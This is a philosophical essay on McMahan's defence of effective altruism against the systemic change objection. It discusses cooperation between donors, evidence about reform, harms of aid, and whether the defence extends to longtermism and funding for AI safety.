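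The example works because the second gift to the lobbyists achieves far more than the first. The philosopher Antonin Broi bases a similar objection on increasing marginal returns. In *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"*, he explains that donors who ignore such returns have little need to cooperate. They can fund the best cause until extra money would do as much good at the next best, and then move on. But Broi says he does not find his objection convincing as it stands.

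In *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2019), Berkey replies that Dietz has misread the critics, who, unlike Dietz, seem to think that effective altruists are wrong about what individuals should do. He also argues that effective altruism isn't objectionably incomplete, because it is a social movement whose members need to be willing to cooperate, and in particular to pool resources, with others who want to do the most good. In a note, Berkey points out that Regan and the philosopher Robert Goodin can explain this requirement without saying that groups themselves have obligations. He finds Dietz's objection to such theories fairly compelling, but says that the movement does not have to take a side.

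Berkey is right about the critics. Srinivasan and Herzog want people to act differently, and Dietz's proposal by itself does not require anyone to do so. Berkey's other answer also solves the two-donor case, since donors who are willing to pool their money will find the lobbyists. But it gives up part of McMahan's first reply. McMahan said that individuals must decide "against the background of what others will in fact do", which is good advice when the others are millions of indifferent strangers. The other donor in Dietz's example is not indifferent, and a conversation could change what she does. Effective altruists have conferences and shared funds, so they often know people like her. Dietz notes that MacAskill himself told a 2017 conference that the community should move from asking how I can do the most good to asking how we can.

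### Evidence about systems

The philosopher Tim Syme thinks effective altruists often misjudge when a reform is worth backing. He published an academic defence of the systemic change objection in 2019 and answered questions about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*. He describes his critique as primarily epistemic. He argues that effective altruists prefer evidence they can measure, but judging a social system takes history, political economy and much speculation. If they leave such evidence out, they may miss better options or fund programmes that help perpetuate the system that causes poverty. He adds that they have ignored the field of social movement studies.

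Syme's article cites McMahan in two notes, one of which refers to the manuscript page where McMahan defends taking other people's conduct as given. Syme also rebuts the charge that critics of charity use talk of systemic change as an excuse for staying rich. He argues that radical work can be as demanding as giving, and that it sometimes requires people to stay fairly affluent for strategic reasons. If so, a critic who gives little may be sincere. This weakens McMahan's suggestion of bad faith, and Berkey could use it as one explanation of the voter who wants higher taxes but keeps her money.

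Syme is less convincing when he suggests that charity may do more harm than good. He thinks giving depends on, and so reinforces, a norm that what people do with their wealth is nobody else's business. One commenter replied that a million dollars given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves roughly 200 lives. For that donation to do more harm than good, reinforcing the norm would have to be worse than losing those 200 lives, which the commenter found highly implausible. The commenter added that donations to socialist causes depend on the same norm.

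Syme conceded that his claim was conjectural and sounded implausible. He said the answer depended on how much one person could contribute to a revolution, how likely socialism was to come about and work, and how much better it would be. The commenter estimated a less than one percent chance that socialism would have done better than capitalism since 1950. This supports Syme's more modest point, because their disagreement about bed nets has become a disagreement about economic history, which no trial of bed nets could resolve.

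In *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, their chapter in the Greaves and Pummer volume, Gabriel and McElwee (2019) point out that effective altruists take "high-value/low-confidence" projects seriously, even without good measurements, when the aim is to prevent human extinction. A general preference for safe bets therefore cannot explain why the movement neglects political work on poverty. Gabriel and McElwee blame an understandable but misguided preference for political neutrality, and recommend that the movement rely less on technological solutions to poverty and more on political ones. It is unclear whether they cite McMahan.

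Their complaint is more damaging than Syme's, because they argue that effective altruists are inconsistent by their own standards. MacAskill had conceded part of it in the same volume, where he called it "perfectly plausible" that the community was neglecting some systemic interventions. *Systemic change*, a Forum post that quotes both passages, objects that large-scale change need not be political.

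### Where the doctor analogy breaks down

McMahan's doctor did not start the war and does not profit from it, but many critics think that affluent people help to sustain global poverty, or at least benefit from the arrangements that cause it. Suppose the doctor owns shares in the company that arms both sides. He should still treat the wounded, but doing so does not excuse him from selling the shares. If affluent people are in his position, McMahan has shown that giving is right but not that it is enough. Freiman sets this issue aside, allowing that people may have a duty to reform unjust institutions to avoid complicity in what those institutions do.

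In a later article, *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations*, Berkey argues that people in severe poverty are unjustly disadvantaged on nearly every theory of justice, because justice requires at least that everyone can meet their basic needs. That requirement is met only when people have what they need, so giving that provides it is one appropriate response to injustice. GiveWell estimates that its recommended charities save a life for roughly every $3,500 to $5,500. Berkey adds that effective altruists can take injustice seriously only if they say that people who benefit from it have an obligation to make sacrifices, an obligation that MacAskill's definition of effective altruism leaves out.

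This is a good answer for people who only benefit from injustice, but people who help cause it also have a reason to stop, and donating does not remove that reason.

The analogy also assumes that treating the victims does not prolong the war. When Berkey retold it in his interview, the victims became wounded soldiers, and soldiers who recover may go back to the fighting. The objections that McMahan found forceful, from Clough and from Deaton's book *The Great Escape*, are of this kind. He describes three ways in which aid can do harm:

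- Charities can get in the way of other agents, especially governments, that might have done the job better.
- Aid can keep popular discontent low enough for a dictator to stay in power, along with the practices that keep people poor.
- When foreigners pay for services that a government should provide, a dictator can spend the country's own money on weapons and soldiers.

McMahan does not notice how much these claims threaten his analogy. If they are true of a particular charity, its donors resemble a doctor whose hospital keeps the war going. The claims also give the institutional critics a reason, which McMahan said they lacked, to think that direct help can be a mistake even for an individual who takes everyone else's conduct as given. Gabriel uses Clough to support his complaint about the movement's methods, since a trial that measures a programme's effects on its recipients can miss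 its effects on public services.

Some of the three claims are more worrying than others for a donor who buys bed nets. The point about weapons applies only if the government would otherwise have bought the nets itself. If it would have let the children die, the gift frees no money for weapons. The claim about discontent is harder to test, and it would count against almost any relief, including the doctor's. Anyone who acts on it must let people die now in the hope that their neighbours' anger will bring down the government. The claim about displaced public services seems the most serious for effective altruists, particularly when a charity runs clinics or schools that compete with the state's for staff.

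Later philosophers have continued to raise this worry. Berkey describes Larry Temkin's 2022 book *Being Good in a World of Need* as moderately sceptical about optimistic estimates of what even the best charities achieve, and says that economists such as Deaton influenced it. Leif Wenar raised similar doubts in 2011 and again in a later attack on effective altruism, to which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied. According to *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Pettigrew took Wenar to argue that GiveWell's recommended charities have bad effects as well as good ones, and that nobody can be sure which effects a gift will have. The post agrees with Pettigrew that neither argument is enough to defeat effective altruism.

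That verdict seems right about the arguments as Pettigrew states them. A programme with some bad effects can still do far more good than harm. Political campaigns also have uncertain side effects, so uncertainty alone does not favour reform over bed nets. Deaton's worry is more specific because he identifies a mechanism by which the harm could outweigh the good. Effective altruists could answer it only by finding out how each country's government responds when a charity arrives.

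## Whether the defence extends to longtermism and AI risk

McMahan's complaint about the critics' ridicule rests on a claim about effective altruists' goals. In the accepted manuscript of *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, he writes that the primary goal of "most of those who identify themselves as effective altruists" is to prevent or relieve suffering and early death from poverty and disease where these problems are worst or affect the most people. He says he knows of no philosophical critic who rejects that goal. If he is right, the critics are ridiculing people they disagree with only about means.

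A copy of *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* from McMahan's website, apparently an earlier draft, describes relieving poverty and disease as the primary goal of effective altruists, without the published version's qualifier "most". It also lacks a parenthesis in which McMahan remarks that the particular goals of the movement's utilitarians may shift as different activities come to promise the most good. So he saw that the goal could change, but he defended the one most effective altruists had at the time. He offers no argument for a donor who gives everything to research on the dangers of AI.

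### How the priorities changed

McMahan's "most" was accurate in 2016. Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the movement's regular survey, notes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. In the 2024 survey, about 35 percent of respondents called AI risk a top priority, against 30 percent for global health and poverty. On average, respondents would have given 37 percent of the movement's resources to helping people in the near term, 35 percent to longtermist causes and 24 percent to animals. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or on stronger versions the chief one.) Highly engaged members favoured longtermist causes over helping people in the near term, by 39 percent to 30, while less engaged members favoured helping people in the near term,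 by 46 percent to 30. 80,000 Hours, the careers organization MacAskill co-founded, now ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing problems facing humanity.

Funding has shifted less than opinions have. The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 and that its grants for technical AI safety (research on how to keep AI systems reliable and under control) rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. The $157 million excludes its work on AI policy. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving approved over $400 million that year to improve the lives of people and farm animals.

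In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a "one-off surge" in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its grants from all donors to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million the year before. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant, $276 million including GiveWell's share, for some 90 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell estimates that the programme will avert roughly 67,000 deaths.

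These figures count against Crary's charge, in a statement for a public debate (*Open to Debate*, 2024), that effective altruism had lost its early focus on extreme poverty and animal suffering. Her charge is more accurate about the movement's most committed members and its careers advice than about its spending.

Gabriel had already seen a drawback in any change of priorities. Effective altruists aim to be neutral between causes and to switch when the evidence changes, which can make the movement look "skittish to outsiders". He contrasts them with the abolitionists and the civil rights movement, whose members stuck to one goal for decades. They became experts, won admirers through their integrity and kept going when the odds seemed to turn against them. McMahan compares effective altruists to abolitionists because contemporaries ridiculed both. Gabriel's contrast makes that comparison less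 flattering, because an abolitionist who left for a more cost-effective cause would have done little to help the slaves.

### What the critics had already said about extinction

The turn towards AI had begun before McMahan wrote, and one of the reviews he was answering takes its title from it. Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, describes a 2015 effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters where, according to a reporter who attended, talk of existential risk dominated much of the programme. She sets out the reasoning with numbers from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future if humanity masters interstellar travel and learns to upload minds to computers. Give that estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right, and suppose that a project lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰.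 The expected gain is then 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. (Srinivasan says this is a hundred billion times better than saving a billion people. On these numbers the factor is actually 10²¹.)

She asks why anyone would still buy malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". She also suspects that users of the model get the answers they want from it, since technology billionaires were funding the research and its conclusion was that their own field mattered most.

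McMahan quotes Srinivasan at length on friendship, mortgages and institutions but never takes up these remarks, which would have complicated his premise. Srinivasan shares the goal of helping the poor, and she mentions that she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly when she was halfway through MacAskill's book. But on existential risk, she was objecting to the goal some effective altruists had chosen.

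Gabriel and Berkey both used existential risk to make a point about efforts that are unlikely to succeed. Gabriel argued that efforts at systemic change could be the best option even with a small chance of success, and that people who care about expected value should see this. He observed in a note that a number of effective altruists had turned to existential risk by the same reasoning.

Berkey uses effective altruists' work on preventing extinction to challenge the institutional critics. He argues that this work shows effective altruists will sometimes prefer an unlikely but enormous benefit to a nearly certain smaller one, so they should be open to unlikely reforms too, and he thinks they mostly are. He suspects that many of the critics think the work on extinction is quite misguided. If so, he cannot see what principle would rank their favoured reforms above both bed nets and efforts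 to prevent extinction.

A critic could answer that donors have some history by which to judge reform, since campaigners have ended slavery and won factory laws, whereas nobody can point to an extinction that a grant prevented. This reply is fair for safety laws or fairer trade rules, but weaker for an anti-capitalist revolution, which Srinivasan herself says would require putting a probability on "an unrecognisably different world". The critic could also say that people owe reform to the victims of unjust institutions but do not owe existence to merely possible people.

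Berkey's comparison also raises a problem for McMahan, who preferred direct help to political reform partly because it was more likely to make a difference. The same reason favours bed nets over AI safety. A donor who funds AI safety because the stakes are so high has to give up this part of McMahan's defence, or at least explain why low odds count against political reform but not against AI safety.

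### Whether critics still share the goal

McMahan's rebuke works because the critics agree that relieving poverty is very important and argue only about how to do it. They share the goal of preventing extinction in a weaker sense, since hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but Crary does not agree that it is as important as longtermists claim. She thinks they start from "trillions of humans they imagine living in the distant future" and reach a frightening conclusion. Because she and the longtermists disagree about how much the goal matters, they cannot settle the dispute by reminding her that they share it.

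The premise holds up better if the case for AI safety leaves out the distant future. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the people now at risk of malaria. Chappell cites an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that reducing catastrophic risks is probably cost-effective even if only people alive today count. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion of them, which is 80 million expected deaths. To prevent as many deaths as the Congo nets, a grant of the same size would have to remove about one part in 1,200 of that risk. No critic who wants to prevent early deaths could object to that aim, but she could still doubt the 1 percent figure or that any grant would have that effect. Those are disagreements about facts and means, the kind McMahan respected in the economists.

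Srinivasan's 10⁻²⁰ is therefore no longer the number to dispute. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, joined the organization to work on global health. In his 2025 letter, he writes that he was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI turned to Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient had helped to start. Hacking a website is far less serious than extinction, but the incident shows that people alive now have a use for safety research.

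### Rescue cases and people who do not exist

Singer's and Unger's arguments start with somebody who needs rescuing. Chappell extends the thought to the future by arguing that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. This seems right for many future people. Suppose a hiker finds a leaking barrel of poison that will reach a village's wells in a hundred years, and could easily have it removed. The children it would kill have not been born, but a reader who thinks she must pull a child out of a pond will struggle to explain why that would permit the hiker to leave the barrel there.

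Extinction is harder to fit into this pattern. If everyone dies, later generations never exist, so none of them is left unrescued like the child in the pond. Chappell recognizes this and calls the difference between improving lives and enabling them to exist a "more serious distinction". He names the philosopher Kieran Setiya among critics who use this distinction to argue that extinction would not be such a great loss.

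Chappell replies that if extra happy lives are merely neutral, a future utopia would be no better than a lifeless rock, and the loss of all future generations would matter so little that a good enough party for people already alive could make up for it. If extra miserable lives are also bad, voluntary extinction looks like the best possible outcome, because it removes the risk of misery without any loss. He finds these conclusions abhorrent. He adds that people who accept the asymmetry should still be longtermists of a kind, since the future could contain enormous suffering.

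Chappell proposes a moderate view that gives extra weight to people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, but also recognises weaker reasons to bring further good lives into existence. He says these weaker reasons can add up to something very significant when enough lives are at stake. Some readers will worry that this leads to Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", on which a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller flourishing one. Chappell answers that the same puzzle about quantity and quality arises within a single life, where nobody denies that additional good moments can be good.

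This is a strong argument against complete indifference to whether humanity continues. It does not establish how much less possible people count than existing people, and whether AI safety should take priority over bed nets depends on that. It also departs from Singer's method, which begins with an intuition that nearly everyone has about a drowning child. There is no equally common intuition that people must make sacrifices so that more happy people will exist. A couple who choose not to have a child they could have raised happily have not done anything comparable to leaving a child to drown.

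McMahan does not discuss in his essay whether his defence extends to longtermism or AI risk. He mentions population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, only as a field where philosophers unknowingly repeat old debates. In a footnote to his moderate proposal, Chappell cites a 2013 work by McMahan alongside one of his own. McMahan also cites the final chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* for its claim that secular ethics is young. In the same chapter, Parfit argues that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 percent of people, because it would end human history. McMahan does not mention that passage, so his citation is not evidence of a view about extinction.

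### Maximizing and very large numbers

*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's later book *What We Owe the Future*, traces even the moderate form of longtermism to the utilitarian idea that the right response to value is to maximize it. If that were true, McMahan could not defend longtermism as he defended Singer and Unger, by separating it from utilitarianism. Chappell's proposal suggests that it is not true, because a person can think that future lives have value and still give more weight to existing people and accept rules against harming anyone.

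Crary's worry about means is harder to answer. She says longtermists treat preventing extinction as a priority that "might justify almost any means, however terrible", and compares them to twentieth-century dictators who excused atrocities by pointing to a future utopia. This is unfair to longtermists who accept moral constraints, and Chappell argues that even utilitarians have practical reasons to respect ordinary moral rules. But many people who are not utilitarians think the rule against killing can give way when enough lives depend on it, and if 10⁵² possible lives count, there will always be enough. A longtermist therefore needs to say either that the rule never gives way or that possible people cannot override it. Singer and Unger could mostly avoid the problem because they were chiefly asking readers to give up their own money.

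McMahan would presumably have to insist on an answer too. He rejected the appeal to personal projects because it seemed to permit killing a stranger, and a view that permitted killing for the sake of the far future would fail the same test.

### The doctor's new job

McMahan compares effective altruists to a doctor treating the victims of a war. A donor who moves her money from bed nets to AI safety is more like a doctor who leaves the ward to help prevent the next war, and a patient might ask Srinivasan's question about the nets.

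The analogy gives no reason to condemn this donor, since McMahan's division of moral labour allows for both doctors. Strong longtermists are now the people most likely to think that the doctor on the ward has chosen badly. Nick Beckstead argues in his chapter of Greaves and Pummer's volume that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important. If he is right, someone who can help to shape it but buys bed nets instead has made a mistake, however admirable she is.

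Berkey also argues in another note that global reforms take so long that many of today's poor would never benefit. A critic who wants the money spent on institutions is therefore asking donors to let present suffering continue for the sake of different people in the future. Berkey leaves open whether that could be justified but denies that respect for today's poor could require it. The same holds for AI safety work, if its main purpose is to protect later generations. Longtermists may have a good reason to leave malaria patients untreated, but they cannot claim to do so for those patients' sake.

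Coefficient Giving has continued to fund both aid to the poor and work on AI risk, and its expectations about AI have helped speed up its spending on the poor. The main reason it gives for the 2026 surge is that it expects more funding later, from its own donors and others. A secondary reason is that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world "massively richer" and reduce the need for aid, so money for global health may do more good now than in twenty years. Careers are harder to divide than budgets, since a graduate who follows 80,000 Hours' advice and goes into AI safety will not spend those years on malaria.

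### Side effects of AI safety work

McMahan told effective altruists to take seriously the economists' warning that aid can strengthen the governments that keep people poor. Crary makes a similar charge about AI. She says longtermists' funders are rushing to build artificial general intelligence while calling it an existential risk, and that longtermists then pay for safety research to protect people from those funders' systems. She does not name the funders, but Elon Musk fits the description. Srinivasan listed him in 2015 as a major supporter of existential risk research, and he has since gone into the AI business.

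Donations for safety research can free an AI company's money for making its models more powerful, just as, in the economists' example, aid can free a dictator's money for arms. There is some evidence that philanthropy bears costs of this kind. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which trains people for careers in AI safety. The programme began with a cohort of five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time. Berger writes that its alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies.

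Whether this helps or harms depends on what the companies would have done otherwise. They already pay some safety researchers millions of dollars a year, so they might have trained more people themselves. If they would have gone without these researchers, the programme has made their systems safer without freeing any of their money. It may still have made the companies look more trustworthy than they are. The economists had a similar fear when they said that aid could keep discontent at a manageable level. Outside groups such as Redwood are less open to this objection when they can publish findings that a company dislikes.

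Nobody can test these possibilities the way researchers test bed nets. Berger lists what a decade of grants has achieved: in global health, over 100,000 lives saved, and in AI safety, a field that barely existed in 2015 and researchers who have done important work in it. That field may turn out to be worth more than the nets, but it would also have grown if the work were mainly helping the companies.

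Donors who fund only malaria charities do not entirely escape the problem. In his letter, Berger says he expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. Coefficient Giving says that much of the future funding behind its decision to spend more on global health now depends on "some extremely volatile assets". If AI fortunes supply that funding, some of the money for bed nets will come from the industry whose products the AI safety grants are meant to make less dangerous.
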